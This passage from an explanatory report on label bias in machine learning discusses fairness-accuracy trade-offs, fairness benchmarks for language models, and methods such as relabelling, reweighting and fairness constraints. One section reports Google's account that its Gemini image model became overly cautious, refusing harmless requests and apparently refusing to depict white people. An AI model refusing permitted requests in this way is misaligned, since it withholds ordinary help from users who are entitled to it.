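| A model that accepts every qualified applicant | 200 | 200 | 88% | 100% |

The fair model loses 12 points in the records column because it correctly labels 120 people whom the managers labeled wrongly. Any model that corrects a mistaken label would lose points in the same way. Developers usually test a model on data held back from training, but this does not help, because the same managers labeled that data too.

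Much research on fair machine learning nevertheless assumes that accuracy and fairness conflict, and looks for the best compromise. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, object that "accuracy" in this research usually means agreement with the labels. If the labels contain past unfairness, a trade-off between fairness and accuracy is one between fairness and unfairness, which they call "tautological". They also note that researchers often write about the "cost of fairness" but seldom about the cost of accuracy, so anyone who wants a fairer model has to justify its lower accuracy. In the invented firm, that would mean justifying the 4 points by which the fair model scores below the replicating one in the records column.

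Cooper and Abrams's main example is American lending, where lenders refused loans to qualified Black applicants. In their account, the data wrongly mark these applicants as defaulters. This is a little imprecise, since someone who never got a loan has no repayment record, and the label is wrong only if the lender counts a refusal as an expected default. Their argument fits hiring better, because firms often use managers' decisions as labels.

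This criticism does not apply to every trade-off. If the labels are accurate and the groups really differ, a model that must accept both groups at the same rate will make more real mistakes about individuals. Whether a firm faces a genuine trade-off therefore depends on how accurate its labels are, which it may not know. Cooper and Abrams suggest that researchers could state how much past unfairness they believe the labels contain and correct for it. They concede that this would introduce new assumptions with their own moral implications.

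### When the gap is real but unjust

Supporters of correction may accept that a firm's records are accurate and still object to the gap they show. Hertweck and her co-authors allow for this objection by distinguishing three stages: the potential people are born with, the abilities they have developed by the time they apply, and what the records show. "We're all equal" could mean that groups have equal potential or that they have equal abilities now. Bias can enter when someone measures those abilities, or earlier, while potential is developing into ability. Hertweck's team calls this earlier influence "life's bias", and it produces much of what this report calls historical bias.

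They illustrate the difference with the example of women who have worse repayment records than men. Lenders may have let men pay late without recording it, in which case the records are misleading. Or women may more often be single parents and find repayment harder, in which case the records are accurate. Because women did not choose either situation, equal acceptance rates may seem the right remedy for both.

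Hertweck and colleagues reject that inference, partly because people disagree about which influences are unjust. Some philosophers hold that any inequality that people are not responsible for is unjust. Others think that parents who read bedtime stories to their children do nothing unjust, even if those children do better at school and the habit is more common in some cultures than others.

Even where everyone agrees that a cause is unjust, equal rates may be the wrong response. One thought experiment involves a painful disorder that shortens life and develops before birth. Every fetus would have the same risk without pollution, but factories raise the risk nearby, and discrimination has left one group too poor to move away. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes recurrent migraines, and a test shows with perfect accuracy who needs it. Doctors who follow the test will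 treat more people in the poorer group because of this injustice. But to equalise the treatment rates, they would have to leave someone with the disorder or give a healthy person migraines for no benefit. Since neither change would help anyone, nobody has grounds to complain about the unequal rates.

Hertweck and her co-authors also give an example in which equal rates seem right although no injustice caused the gap. After a flood, a rescue service sends its drones wherever they are likely to save the most people. One group lives mostly in a crowded city and the other mostly in the suburbs, only because people slightly prefer neighbours from their own group. City residents end up ten times more likely to be rescued. The researchers think fairness requires the service to move towards equal chances, since everyone needs rescuing equally. They are less confident in this example than in the other,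 and they accept that the service must also consider the total number of lives saved.

The example of the disorder is an imperfect analogy for hiring. A healthy person has no use for the treatment, but nearly everyone who applies for a job wants it, and an applicant who is less qualified because of discrimination does have a complaint. The paper's reply is that other apparent benefits can also harm the people who get them, such as a place at a university that is too demanding. That may be true, but few of the people a firm turns away would be harmed by getting the job. The example is enough to refute the general rule that an unjust cause always requires equal rates. A case for equal rates in hiring could still succeed, but it would also have to show why this employer should bear the burden of an injustice it may not have caused.

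### Describing and deciding

In all these cases, someone uses the model to decide what happens to a person. Other models only have to describe the world, and unfairness in the data may be part of what they should represent accurately. Cooper and Abrams cite the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who associates accuracy with what one "ought to believe" and fairness with what one "ought to do".

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) classifies tests of language models in a similar way. A *descriptive* question has a factual answer, such as which of two countries has the higher share of Christians. A *normative* question depends on values, such as who should get a loan. A *correlation* test leaves open whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. One example is asking a model to complete "The woman worked as".

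Demartini and his co-authors give the example of an image search for "nurse", where the right results also depend on the purpose of the search. A journalist writing about the workforce wants pictures that match the profession's mix of men and women. A hospital designing a recruitment poster may want to show that men are welcome, so a page of women would be of little use to it, however accurate. Even the journalist needs to specify a country and a year, because the share of men among nurses varies with both.

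The distinction explains why people disagree about such a search, but it doesn't settle what the search engine should show, because a single word isn't enough to determine what the user wants. One solution is to let the user choose. Wang and colleagues give an example from translation. The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" does not indicate the doctor's sex, so a translation tool can offer both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor". An image search could offer a similar choice, but this would add a step for users who only wanted a picture.

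Google made the choice for its users in February 2024, when it added pictures of people to its Gemini app. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at the company, explained the results in a blog post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Google had tuned the system to show a range of people because someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may well want one. But the tuning did not account for requests that clearly should not produce a range. The technology site MobileSyrup reported racially diverse groups of Nazi-era German soldiers and non-white people in pictures of the American Founding Fathers. Gizmodo (2024) also described Black Vikings and an apparent refusal to depict white people. Raghavan said that Google had not intended these results and that, separately, the model had become too cautious and was refusing harmless requests.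 About three weeks after the launch, Google stopped the app from generating pictures of people while it worked on a fix.

This is Google's account of its own failure, but the reported pictures are consistent with it. Google had applied a correction suited to open requests to requests with a factual answer, where the historical record needed no correction. Critics of correction can fairly cite the episode as an example of the harm correction can do. It is weaker evidence against correcting the pictures produced for open requests, where a model that followed its training pictures might show the same kind of football player every time.

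### Predicting prejudice without acting on it

The case for keeping bias is clearer when a language model stands in for survey respondents. A researcher might ask a model to answer as people of a certain age, sex and region would, to test a questionnaire before paying for real interviews. Suppose that 30% of a town's landlords would rather not let to immigrants. If a model plays 1,000 of these landlords, about 300 of them should express that preference. To help immigrants, developers might train the model to give only tolerant answers. A council that relied on the simulation would then underestimate discrimination and might cancel a programme against it, leaving immigrants worse off.

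The same forecast becomes harmful if a letting agency uses it to decide which applicants to put forward, because the agency would then act on the landlords' prejudice. A model that serves both the council and the agency must be able to predict unfair treatment without recommending it.

*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this, although not in surveys. The researchers wrote 697 scenarios about hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation, each involving two people with identical qualifications, one from a historically privileged group and one from a disadvantaged group. They asked each model who was *likely* to get the better outcome and, separately, who *should*. A model's score was the share of scenarios in which it treated the two people equally when asked who should,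 minus the share in which it treated them equally when asked who was likely. A model that always predicted a difference and never recommended one would score 1, and a model that gave equal answers just as often to both questions would score 0.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.55 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.52, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored −0.14. The other three models (GPT-OSS 120B, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-32B) separated the questions in some fields but not others. When the two people differed in race, among other things, Opus 4.6 predicted different outcomes in 82% of scenarios and GPT-5.5 in 2%. A model that almost never predicts unequal treatment seems a poor choice for simulating a town with prejudiced landlords, though it might be reasonable for advising a letting agency. The researchers used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, to grade the answers.

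The scores depend heavily on how the researchers phrased the questions. In a simplified version, removing one word such as "should" or "likely" moved a model's average by up to 0.46. In hiring and housing, the "should" question also told the model to pick one person, which made it hard for the model to express equal treatment. Without that instruction, GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.02. When the models had to choose, all six favoured whichever person came first in the question. Bhargava and colleagues also did not score the predictions for accuracy. In education, three of the models tended to predict an advantage for the disadvantaged person. The figures therefore show that some models answer the two questions differently, but not which model best describes real discrimination.

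### Tests of difference awareness

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* starts from the suspicion that developers were teaching models to ignore differences between groups even where the differences matter. Of the 37 earlier fairness tests it reviews, 32 rewarded models for treating every group the same. The paper adds eight tests, four descriptive and four normative, with 2,000 questions each. The expected answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the other half. One question that calls for a distinction asks which religious group a synagogue could restrict itself to when hiring an executive director, and American law allows it to prefer Jewish candidates.

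*Difference awareness* is the share of first-half questions that a model answers correctly. Each question has three options, so guessing gives about 33%. A model could score well by distinguishing between groups every time, so a second measure, *contextual awareness*, also counts the questions on which it made a distinction when it shouldn't have. Contextual awareness is A / (A + W), where A is the number of correct distinctions and W is the number of unwarranted ones.

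Wang and her co-authors tested ten models in late 2024. Google's Gemma-2 9b and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored between 0.95 and 1 on older fairness tests but rarely reached 0.75 on either of the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. The researchers also told the models to be unbiased, an easy correction that developers sometimes use. This lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. After such an instruction, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would say that neither sex was.

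That answer is false, so the descriptive results are hard to dismiss, but the normative results are easier to dispute. In one test, the model has to say whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black or white Americans as management analysts. The researchers count "Black Americans" as correct because they are underrepresented in that job. Someone who opposes affirmative action would call this a political opinion, and a model that chose "no additional effort" might depart from the researchers' view without getting any fact wrong. Wang and her co-authors acknowledge that people may hold other values, and they advise users to pick the tests that suit their purpose, so the labels in a fairness test can be as disputable as a manager's hiring decisions.

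More recent models still do badly on the normative tests. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran all four tests on ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. They suspected that models fall back on equal treatment because it is an easier rule to apply, so they also asked in two steps, having the model decide whether group membership mattered in the situation before it answered the question. The table gives GPT-5.6-Luna's difference awareness.

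| Test | Asked directly | Told to remove bias (average of three prompts) | Asked in two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which assumption is more harmful | 17% | 1% | 42% |
| Which phrase is more harmful | 27% | 12% | 44% |
| Affirmative action by occupation | 77% | 25% | 90% |
| Cultural appropriation | 40% | 12% | 56% |

Two other recent models, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1, scored 29% and 12% on affirmative action when asked directly, which is worse than guessing and much worse than GPT-5.6-Luna. A general instruction to remove bias made GPT-5.6-Luna do worse on every test, as it had with the 2024 models.

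The table overstates the benefit of asking in two steps because it covers only the questions on which the model was supposed to distinguish between groups. On the affirmative-action test as a whole, the model's accuracy fell from 60% to 52%. Zhang and colleagues used equal numbers of both kinds of question, so these figures imply that its score on the equal-treatment questions dropped from 44% to 14%. Those questions concern occupations such as sewing machine operator, in which the researchers see no shortage of either group. With the two-step method, the model usually recommended helping one group anyway.

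## Methods for correcting biased labels and what they assume

A firm that believes its records contain errors usually does not know which entries are wrong. To correct for the errors, it can replace labels, change how much each record counts, constrain the training, or limit the applicant information given to the model. Unless the firm collects new evidence, it has to assume something about how the errors arose, and a method that works if that assumption is true can make the errors worse if it is false.

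### Collecting better labels

The most direct remedy is to replace the biased label with one closer to the ground truth. A hospital that has been predicting patients' medical costs could predict their illnesses instead. The new label must be available for the kind of people the model will assess, and it must not share the old label's bias. Employers often can't meet either condition, because job performance is known only for people who were hired and is usually rated by a supervisor, who may share the old label's bias. Sengamedu and Pham (2023) point out in *FAIRLABEL* that reassessing old loan and job applications is also hard, because the detailed information behind the decisions has often been lost and new assessors may have the same prejudices as the old ones.

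Checking every label is expensive, so some researchers look for ways to identify the suspicious ones. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) traces a model's mistakes on test cases back to the training examples that contributed most to them. This requires some trustworthy test labels. Another technique, *confident learning*, doesn't need them and flags records for which a trained model predicts a different label with high confidence. It would not help the invented firm, because a model trained on all 1,000 files gives a qualified applicant from group B only a 40% chance of acceptance, so its predictions agree with the 120 wrongful rejections.

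Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, found the same weakness in a test on 30,000 pictures of faces labeled with outlines of regions in each picture. When they shrank half of the women's outlines and left the men's unchanged, confident learning estimated an error rate of 15.0% for women, up from 3.1% before the change, and about 3% for men. When they shrank all of the women's outlines, it detected the bias less clearly, because the model had learned the shrunken outlines as correct. The technique therefore works best on moderate bias and is least reliable when all of a group's labels are biased.

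### Relabelling

Sengamedu and Pham propose an algorithm for changing the labels. A developer trains a model only on the favoured group and uses it to predict decisions for the disfavoured group. If the model predicts acceptance for someone recorded as rejected, the developer changes that person's label to "accepted". The developer then trains the final model on the altered data.

This works perfectly in the invented firm, where the model learns from group A's files that managers accept qualified people, and so finds and corrects the 120. But it works only because the managers judged group A well and "qualified" means the same thing in both groups. If the files included an aptitude test that scored everyone in group B too low, the rule learned from group A would carry that error into group B's new labels.

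The method has an optional step for firms that were too generous to the favoured group. It trains a model on the disfavoured group and changes to a rejection any acceptance in the favoured group that this model would reject. This step alone would mark all 200 of group A's acceptances at the invented firm as mistakes, because a model trained only on group B rejects everyone. The firm therefore has to know whether its managers were too harsh on one group or too easy on the other, since either could produce a gap in acceptance rates.

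On artificial data with planted errors, the method's rate of correct changes was 86.7%, compared with 71.9% for a simpler version that trained on everyone. It also changed slightly more labels that were already correct, so some people would get a positive label they had not earned. On three real datasets, Sengamedu and Pham could show only that outcomes for the two groups moved closer together, which the method is designed to achieve whether or not its changes are correct.

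### Reweighting

A developer can also leave every label alone and make some records count for more in training. *Recovering from Biased Data*, by Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl, gives a formula for the weight on the disfavoured group's positive labels:

Z = (1 − p(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − p))

Here p is the share of group A with a positive label, and ν is the share of group B's true positives that the records mark as negative. The invented firm can't observe ν, but it can calculate ν if it assumes that the groups are equally qualified. Under that assumption, group B's acceptance rate should be 40%, but it is 16%, so the records mark 60% of the group's true positives as negative. With p = 0.4 and ν = 0.6, Z is 0.84 / 0.24, or 3.5.

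Group B's 80 acceptances now count as 280, against 420 rejections, which brings its positive share to 40%. Among its 200 qualified applicants, the weighted acceptances outnumber the rejections by 280 to 120, so the model accepts all 200. The 300 unqualified applicants have no acceptances to weight, so the model still rejects them. Any weight above 1.5 would have had the same effect, because 80 × 1.5 is 120, so the exact weight matters less than the belief that group B's share ought to be 40%.

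That belief could be wrong. Suppose the column headed "qualified" records a pass in a written test, which 200 people in each group achieved, and the managers also interviewed everyone who passed. Perhaps all 400 could do the job, and the managers turned down 120 people in group B out of prejudice. Or the managers may have correctly judged from the interviews that only 80 of those in group B could do it. The records and the weight of 3.5 would be the same in both cases, but in the second case using that weight would lead the firm to hire 120 unqualified people.

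Favier and colleagues derived the range of true rates consistent with a set of records if mislabelling depends only on a person's group and true label. For the invented firm, their formula allows any rate from 16% to 40% for group B. The rate is 16% if the managers made no mistakes and 40% if they wrongly rejected 120 people. To work out which rate is correct, the firm needs evidence from outside its files, such as a trial in which it hires some of the people it would normally reject, because further analysis of the same files would not help.

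Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, put reweighting on a more general footing. They suppose that there is an unknown, unbiased function, y_true, which gives the chance that a person with features x deserves each label y. The records come from a different function, y_bias. The people who assigned the labels were trying to be accurate but had a bias, so y_bias is as close to y_true as it can be while containing a certain amount of unfairness. (Closeness here is KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.) It follows that

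y_true(y | x) ∝ y_bias(y | x) × exp(Σ λₖ cₖ(x, y))

Each cₖ expresses a fairness condition that the true labels satisfy, such as equal acceptance rates, and the number λₖ reflects how badly the records violate it. The symbol ∝ means the results still need scaling so that the chances add up to 1. Jiang and Nachum prove that training on the biased labels with weights based on this formula is equivalent to training on the true labels, although for a slightly different mix of people.

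Nobody knows the λₖ in advance, so an algorithm searches for them. For equal acceptance rates it runs as follows:

1. Give every record the same weight, set every λₖ to zero and train a model.
2. For each protected group, compute Δₖ, the model's acceptance rate for the group minus its rate for everyone.
3. Replace λₖ with λₖ − sΔₖ, where s is a small step size. This raises λₖ for a group with too few acceptances.
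4. For each person, add up the λₖ of the groups they belong to and call the exponential of the sum *v*. Give the record a weight of v/(1 + v) if its label is positive and 1/(1 + v) if it is negative.
5. Train again with these weights, and repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

In the invented firm, with group B as the protected group, λ would rise until an acceptance in that group counted more than 1.5 times as much as a rejection. The model would then accept all 200 qualified applicants, the rates would match, and λ would stop changing.

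Jiang and Nachum tested the algorithm on five standard datasets, where it usually produced smaller gaps between groups than rival methods did. Those datasets contain no true labels, so they couldn't check whether the algorithm had recovered the truth. They could check this with pictures of handwritten digits, after changing the labels of a random 20% of the training pictures to "2". An ordinary model then read 88.18% of the test digits correctly, the reweighted one 96.16%, and a model trained on the true labels 97.85%. Reweighting recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the researchers had told the algorithm that 2s make up 10% of digits. An employer would need to know the equivalent fact about its applicants, which is usually in dispute.

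### Constraining the training

Another approach is to have the algorithm search for the model that best matches the biased records among those that meet a fairness condition. One such condition is *equal opportunity*, the half of equalized odds that requires the model to accept the same share of people with a positive label in each group. Blum and Stangl proved that imposing this condition can improve accuracy on the true labels. Under their assumptions, the model that agrees best with the biased records, among those satisfying equal opportunity, is the best possible model for the true labels.

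The theorem assumes that group A's records are accurate. The best possible rule for each group must accept the same share of people and make the same proportion of errors, η, scattered at random, which implies that the two groups have equal base rates. In group B, each true positive stays in the data with probability β₊ and each true negative with probability β₋. The records then mark a share ν of the remaining positives as negative, whatever the person's other features. The developers have unlimited data, and the model can take group membership into account. If r is group B's share of the population, the constraint recovers the best model when both of these hold:

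(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋) > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)) > 0

If the upper inequality fails, the algorithm does better by rejecting everyone, and if the lower one fails, it does better by accepting everyone. For the invented firm, r = 0.5, η = 0, ν = 0.6, and β₊ = β₋ = 1, so the expressions equal 0.4 and 1.

The firm's files show why. Without a constraint, the algorithm rejects everyone in group B because this produces only 80 disagreements with the managers. With the constraint, a model that accepts none of group B's 80 must also accept none of group A's 200, which raises the total to 280 disagreements. Accepting every qualified applicant produces only 120, so the algorithm does that instead. This result depends on having enough accurate records from group A. If fewer than 100 of the applicants came from group A, with the same 40% qualified, rejecting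 everyone would again produce fewer disagreements.

A developer does not need to know how much bias there is, which is an advantage over choosing a weight by hand. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) showed that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient. It also relaxed some of the assumptions. For example, the error rate can vary from person to person up to a limit, and a similar result holds for any population if the model may decline to judge a few cases at a penalty.

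The choice of constraint matters because full equalized odds would rule out the correct model. That model's acceptance rates among people labelled "rejected" differ between the groups. Blum and Stangl also considered demographic parity inadequate, but their counterexample involves people missing from the data. Sharma and Deshpande worked out the conditions under which demographic parity recovers the best model, and the invented firm meets them.

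The assumption that mislabelling is random is harder to relax. Suppose that half of group B's 200 qualified applicants have taken a career break, and that the managers accepted 80 of the 100 without a break and nobody with one. A model that accepts everyone in group B without a break and rejects everyone with one accepts all 80 people labelled "accepted", so it satisfies equal opportunity. It differs from the managers' decisions on only 20 applicants, whereas accepting every qualified applicant would differ on 120. The algorithm will therefore learn the prejudiced rule. Reweighting can't help either, because group B has no accepted applicants with breaks to give more weight to. Relabelling could help if enough people in group A had taken breaks and the managers had not held it against them.

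### Label bias and selection bias need different remedies

Favier and colleagues asked which remedies suit which kind of bias. They imagine a fair world that produces the true labels and a process that distorts those labels before they reach the data. The table shows why the kind of distortion matters for three types of applicant from a disfavoured group. In each column, the distortion affects 60% of the qualified people, chosen at random.

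| True share qualified | Share recorded as qualified if 60% of qualified people have the wrong label | Share recorded as qualified if 60% of qualified people are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 29% |
| 90% | 36% | 78% |
| 99% | 40% | 98% |

Missing people change the odds of a positive label by the same factor in every row, so giving each remaining positive a weight of 2.5 restores all the true shares. Wrong labels change the odds by a different factor in each row, so restoring the true shares would take a weight of 4 in the top row, 16 in the middle one and 151 in the bottom one. Favier and his co-authors accordingly find that *reweighing*, a common version of reweighting, is in effect a remedy for selection bias. Jiang and Nachum's formula for equal acceptance rates also multiplies a group's odds by a constant, so it describes a labeller who is unsure about borderline candidates and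 seldom rejects an obviously good one. Blum and Stangl could still prove that reweighting works for label bias because they require only the right yes-or-no answer, which is easier to get than the right probability.

Constraints that equalize acceptance rates, by contrast, handle label bias better than selection bias. Label bias leaves the applicants in the data unchanged, so if a fair model would accept both groups at the same rate, it will also do so on the biased data. Selection bias changes which applicants are in the data, so the rates may no longer match. Suppose that 120 of the invented firm's qualified applicants from group B had never entered its files, leaving 80 qualified people and 300 unqualified ones. A perfect model would accept 21% of the people on file from group B and 40% of those from group A. If a developer forces the rates to match, the most accurate model accepts 152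 people from group B, of whom 72 are unqualified. Used on all 500 applicants from group B, it would accept 54% of them, compared with 40% of group A, so the correction goes too far and puts group A at a disadvantage.

An earlier experiment by Wick and colleagues on artificial data fits this analysis. Models trained to equalise rates did well under label bias but overshot under selection bias, except for one whose developers measured the gap in acceptance rates on a separate, representative sample. That sample had no labels, so a firm that suspects selection bias might be able to collect a similar one fairly cheaply.

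Favier's team got less clear-cut results in its own tests with artificial data. As expected, a method that constrains the model during training dealt best with label bias and struggled with selection bias. But reweighing did poorly even on selection bias, and the researchers could only guess that it doesn't combine well with the type of model they used.

Some firms face both problems at once, and the biases can offset each other in the groups' rates of positive labels. In an example equivalent to one from Blum and Stangl, 200 of the 800 people in group B are qualified, the same 25% as in group A. The records mislabel half of the qualified people and omit two-thirds of the unqualified ones. That leaves 400 people, 100 of whom have a positive label, which is again 25%. A developer who compares the groups' rates will see nothing to reweight, although half of the qualified people have the wrong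 label. An equal-opportunity constraint can still recover the best model here.

Records can sometimes rule out an explanation, even if they can't confirm one. In one of Favier and colleagues' examples, an employer accepts no men with only a bachelor's degree, three-quarters of those with a master's and all of those with a doctorate. For women the figures are zero, a half and two-thirds. Each of the women's rates is two-thirds of the men's, as would happen if men and women with the same degree were equally suitable and the employer turned down a third of the suitable women at random. In that case, removing sex from the data before training is a reasonable remedy, provided that other features don't reveal it. The same figures rule out the explanation that equal shares of all male and female applicants were suitable and random mislabelling caused the whole gap, because under that kind of mislabelling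 the share of suitable applicants would have to be about 71% among men and at most 41% among women.

### Corrections tested on known errors

These theorems describe idealised populations. For real data, *Position* (2026) calls reweighting and constrained training "empirical trial-and-error", because no theory predicts which change to a dataset will produce a model with the desired behaviour. Tests on data with known errors are therefore valuable, but recent ones have given mixed results.

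Parikh and colleagues tried eight existing remedies on the face pictures after shrinking half of the women's outlines. The remedies included fairness constraints, methods that hide group membership from the model, and methods designed for random labelling errors. They scored each model by how well its outlines overlapped with the original ones. The score was 5.5 percentage points worse for women than for men without any remedy, and 5.5 to 6.7 points worse with one, so none of the remedies narrowed the gap. This is probably because the errors all lay along the edges of the outlines and so, like the prejudice against career breaks, followed a pattern that a model could learn.

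The damaged labels would also have misled a developer without the original outlines about the size of the gap. As the share of damaged outlines rose from 50% to 75%, the gap measured against those labels fell from 11.4 points to 10.0, while the true gap grew from 5.5 to 17.0.

The new method did much better on the faces. During training, the model receives each picture's group, so it can learn the two styles of outline separately. After training, it treats every picture as if it came from the group with the better labels. This cut the gap from 5.5 points to 0.5, and from 21.0 to 8.9 when all the women's outlines were damaged. On pictures of skin lesions, the older remedies did help, reducing a gap of 19.6 points to between 13 and 15, and the new method reduced it to 6.7. On pictures of cells, the new method did no better than an ordinary fairness constraint. Like Sengamedu and Pham's relabelling,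 it assumes that one group has good labels and that this group's standard suits everyone. If the labels are bad for both groups, the model will reproduce a bad standard.

*ProbLog4Fairness* has developers state their assumption about how the bias arose as an explicit rule, which is then used in training. One test used face pictures whose labels for "mouth slightly open" were unreliable. Training on cleaned labels improved the model's score by about 10%. Training on the unreliable labels, with a rule that errors depended on whether the face was smiling, was blurred or had high cheekbones, achieved part of that improvement. Those three features did correlate with the errors, so the test shows what a good assumption can achieve but not how a developer would find one.

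*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for caution about collecting more records from the group a biased model treats badly, as many organisations would. Using seven datasets, the researchers removed some or all of a disadvantaged group's records from the training data, or changed some of its positive labels to negative, and then tested the models on unaltered data. Missing records did less harm than they had expected from earlier research, and wrong labels could do far more, especially when other features revealed people's group. The invented firm is an extreme case, because if it deleted all of group B's files, its model would learn from group A to accept qualified people and would treat group B correctly. The unaltered test data may still be biased, however, since one of the datasets records reoffending, which the authorities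 may detect unevenly.

### Restricting the features

A developer can also solve the career-break example by withholding both group membership and career breaks from the model. The model will then accept all 400 qualified people, for the same reason that deleting group membership worked on the original files. This method leaves the biased labels as they are but removes the information a model needs to reproduce the bias. As the inheritance formula for the admissions experiment showed, a model reproduces a prejudice against women only to the extent that its inputs reveal who is a woman.

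In that experiment, Isley and colleagues compared several ways of hiding gender. *Orthogonalisation* adjusts the numbers in an embedding so that none of them correlates with gender. If it removed every trace of gender, women would make up the same share of those admitted as of applicants. That would be a poor result if the women who applied were stronger on average, because they would lose places. In practice, the method left a moderate bias and admitted a weaker class than the best alternative.

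*Redaction*, which hides names and pronouns, leaves enough traces of gender in the text for a model to inherit the prejudice.

*Marginalisation* predicts a score for the male and female versions of each application and averages the two, so changing the name and pronouns can't affect the result. It generally did best among the methods for hiding gender, but it penalised women unfairly. The baseline model favoured the female version of an application by 0.64 points, which seems to have reflected merits that the embeddings had missed and that women more often had. If the two versions count equally, averaging takes about 0.32 points from each woman's score and adds the same amount to each man's, so women lose credit for real merits. The method admitted far fewer women than the best alternative, and the class it admitted was less academically prepared.

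That alternative started from the criteria that ought to matter, the 396 items of the officers' rubric. A language model scored each application on these items, and the researchers trained their prediction model on the scores without the embeddings. Transcripts supplied 335 of the items, such as grades in particular subjects, and the rest came from letters, essays and résumés. The rubric scores were weak predictors of gender, with an AUC of 61.7%, where guessing gives 50%. At every level of added prejudice, the resulting model had almost no bias in the name-swapping test, and the class it admitted was the most balanced and had the highest original scores.

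Adding the embeddings back made the model better at predicting the biased scores and worse at predicting the original ones. Once the rubric has captured what the officers care about, the embeddings mainly add the prejudice. A developer who had only the biased scores would have wrongly chosen the model with the embeddings.

The comparison somewhat favours the rubric. The researchers based it on the officers' own scoring guide and then treated the officers' scores as the truth, so the rubric was bound to contain most of what determined those scores. First-year grades are a more independent test, and the rubric models also selected better students than the embeddings did by that measure, although only among people who had enrolled. The rubric also has to be reasonably complete. When the researchers used random subsets of its features, the bias stayed near zero but the quality of the class fell.

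A rubric offers much less protection when the prejudice works through a legitimate rubric item. Isley and colleagues tested this by adding points for applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men, and taking points from everyone else. The rubric included an applicant's subject, which is a legitimate item, and the model learned to overvalue those three subjects. The rubric model still passed the name-swapping test and admitted more women than the embedding model did. But as the advantage given to those subjects grew, the rubric model admitted weaker classes, and eventually its class was worse than the embedding model's.

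## The argument for replicating existing practice

A correction can fail because its assumptions are false, but copying the records may be worse, so supporters of replication have to show that a faithful copy is useful in its own right. They have several arguments, and an organization can accept some without accepting the others. For example, a hospital may want accurate forecasts of its own delays without thinking the delays are fair.

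### Matching the data to the clientele

A model usually does best on cases like the ones it learned from, so a firm with unusual customers has reason to train on unusual data. Imagine a call centre that wants software to understand callers and route their calls. Each week 9,000 callers have a northern accent and 1,000 have a southern one. The firm can afford to transcribe 10,000 past calls for training. If it ignores accent when choosing them, it will get about 9,000 northern calls and 1,000 southern ones. If it wants equal representation, it will pick 5,000 of each.

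Suppose that training the software on recordings of one accent doesn't help it with the other. After training on 1,000 recordings of an accent, it misroutes 15% of calls in that accent. The rate falls to 11% after 2,000 recordings, 8% after 5,000, 6.3% after 8,000 and 6% after 9,000.

| Training calls (northern / southern) | Northern calls misrouted per week | Southern calls misrouted per week | Total |
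|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 / 1,000 | 540 | 150 | 690 |
| 8,000 / 2,000 | 567 | 110 | 677 |
| 5,000 / 5,000 | 720 | 80 | 800 |

Supporters of replication would choose the skewed data because the software makes 110 fewer mistakes a week with them than with the balanced data. That choice disadvantages southern callers, because the software then misroutes 15% of their calls and only 6% of northern ones.

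The middle row is a problem even for a firm that cares only about the total. An extra thousand recordings improve the software's accuracy more for an accent that is rare in its training data than for a common one, so southern callers should make up a larger share of the best mix than of the clientele. The exact mix depends on the invented error rates, but the same reasoning applies wherever additional data bring diminishing returns.

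Mistakes about a small group can also be hard to catch. Demartini and colleagues warn that unbalanced data commonly lead to "unknown unknowns", errors a model makes with high confidence. A call centre that passed only the calls the model was unsure about to a human operator would miss these errors. And if southern callers gave up ringing, next year's records would make the clientele look even more northern.

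This argument concerns which cases to include in the data and does not justify keeping wrong labels. For example, a firm whose applicants are mostly engineers has a reason to train on engineers' files, but not to keep its managers' unfair assessments of those applicants.

### Forecasting what an operation will do

Some models have to predict how an organisation will behave, including how it will behave unfairly. *Predicting pediatric diagnostic imaging patient no-show and extended wait-times* (2025) describes one such project at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The researchers compared six types of model for predicting which children would miss a radiology appointment and which would wait more than an hour, so that schedulers could arrange help for them.

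Suppose at another hospital, patients who need an interpreter wait 90 minutes on average and everyone else waits 40. An analyst who dislikes this gap edits the records so that both groups appear to wait 45 minutes. A model trained on the edited records will tell a patient who needs an interpreter to expect a 45-minute wait, and that patient may miss the last bus home. The hospital's managers could narrow this unfair gap by hiring more interpreters, but they will see no reason to, because the forecasts don't show the gap.

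This argument is very strong for pure forecasting, but few forecasts are used only to predict. If the managers adopt 90 minutes as next year's target for patients who need an interpreter, they are using the forecast to decide how long those patients should wait. The forecast also depends on the operation staying the same, so it will be wrong as soon as the hospital hires the interpreters. And the records may not show how the operation really works. If patients who walk out after two hours have no recorded wait, the model will underestimate the delays.

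The invented firm with 1,000 applicants could also forecast its managers' offers by modeling their decisions, as long as it used the underlying probabilities. The yes-or-no model would not work for this because it predicts no offers to group B.

### Removing inconsistency from human judgement

People who judge many cases are inconsistent. They get tired or bored, and they mark an average application down if the one before it was brilliant. A formula fitted to their past judgements applies the same rule to every case, so its judgements may be better than theirs. Psychologists call this method *judgmental bootstrapping*.

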